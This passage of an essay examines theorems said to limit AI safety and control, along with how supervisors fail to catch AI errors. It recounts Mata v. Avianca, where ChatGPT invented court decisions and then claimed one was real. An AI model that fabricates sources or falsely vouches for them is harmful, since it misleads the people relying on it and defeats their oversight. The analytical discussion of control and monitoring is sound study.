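The entries on robot ethics and containment depend on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result about programs that may never stop. It implies that no program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether that program will behave in a certain way. That rules out a universal test for harmful AI, but engineers can still design a particular system to be easy to check.

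The entry on uncontrollability sounds the most alarming but has the weakest support. Its proof uses paradoxes such as the order "disobey this order", which nobody can obey. Brcic and Yampolskiy admit that the proof, which comes from Yampolskiy's own earlier work, applies equally to controlling people, even oneself. They leave open whether people could control a machine that uses common sense, infers what they mean, or decides what is best for them in the long term. A machine would need to understand people to do any of these things, so if the Ingenia theorem held for human behaviour, it would count against these options.

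A newer result concerns truthfulness. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know", and trusted if people assume it is safe. An AGI must have some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

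In the simplest version of the proof, a program asks the AI system whether the program itself will eventually stop. If the system answers "yes", the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. A safe system, meaning one that never makes a false claim, therefore cannot answer "yes". So the program stops, and anyone who trusts the system can prove this, but the system itself cannot say so. The proof is sound, but its definitions are very strict. A system that failed only on trick programs like this one could still be extremely useful, and never making a false claim would not prevent a system from doing harm by its actions.

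Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that logical results of this kind rule out "100%-guarantees" of security. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises such a guarantee. But we accept small risks from bridges and medicines, and these theorems don't establish how small the risk from AI could be.

### Trusting a decoy

Van Rooij and Guest are more concerned about people replacing workers or participants in experiments with decoys, which only seem to have human judgement. They write in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* that decoys are not hard to unmask with careful tests or even common sense. So the harm comes partly from people not testing them.

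A New York court case from 2023, *Mata v. Avianca*, is a well-documented example. Steven Schwartz, an experienced lawyer, used ChatGPT to find earlier decisions that would help a man suing the airline Avianca. ChatGPT invented several decisions, with quotations. When Schwartz asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT replied that the decision was real. Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases, and the judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

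A human assistant might have misread a court decision or missed an important one, but would have been very unlikely to invent several. Schwartz told the court that he had not realised ChatGPT could do this. The harm was small because the other side checked, but people may make the same mistake when nobody else is checking.

Errors in unexpected places can make a more accurate system more dangerous. Suppose a human makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, and a supervisor who knows where people tend to go wrong catches 18 of them, leaving 2. A machine makes only 5 errors in the same decisions, but the supervisor doesn't know where to look and catches 1, leaving 4, twice as many as the human.

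Supervisors can learn where a particular system goes wrong. Lawyers, for example, now have good reason to look up every case that an AI system cites. But a new version may make different errors, and people who leave the work to machines may lose the ability to notice them. Van Rooij and Guest fear a similar loss of skill among psychologists who automate their theorising. If the theorem holds for human behaviour, more training might make the errors rarer without making them more like human errors, so the danger of missing them would remain.

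### Not humanlike or not capable

A machine that cannot be made humanlike may still be able to do a great deal. Suppose two machines fail the test in AI-by-Learning. One fails because it is bad at almost everything, which also makes it fairly harmless unless people trust it with important decisions. The other is better than any expert at finding flaws in software, but cannot tell which uses of that skill people would object to. Being unlike humans does not make this second machine any less able to attack a hospital's computers, and it leaves engineers with one fewer way to make the machine safe.

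If the theorem held for actual human behaviour, it would point to the second case for specialised systems, because it would limit how humanlike they could become without limiting their special skill. It would point to the first case for machines with a broad range of ordinary skills, because a machine that had learned those skills would agree with people often enough to pass the test. But van Rooij and colleagues proved the theorem for data that need not come from humans, so it does not establish either case.
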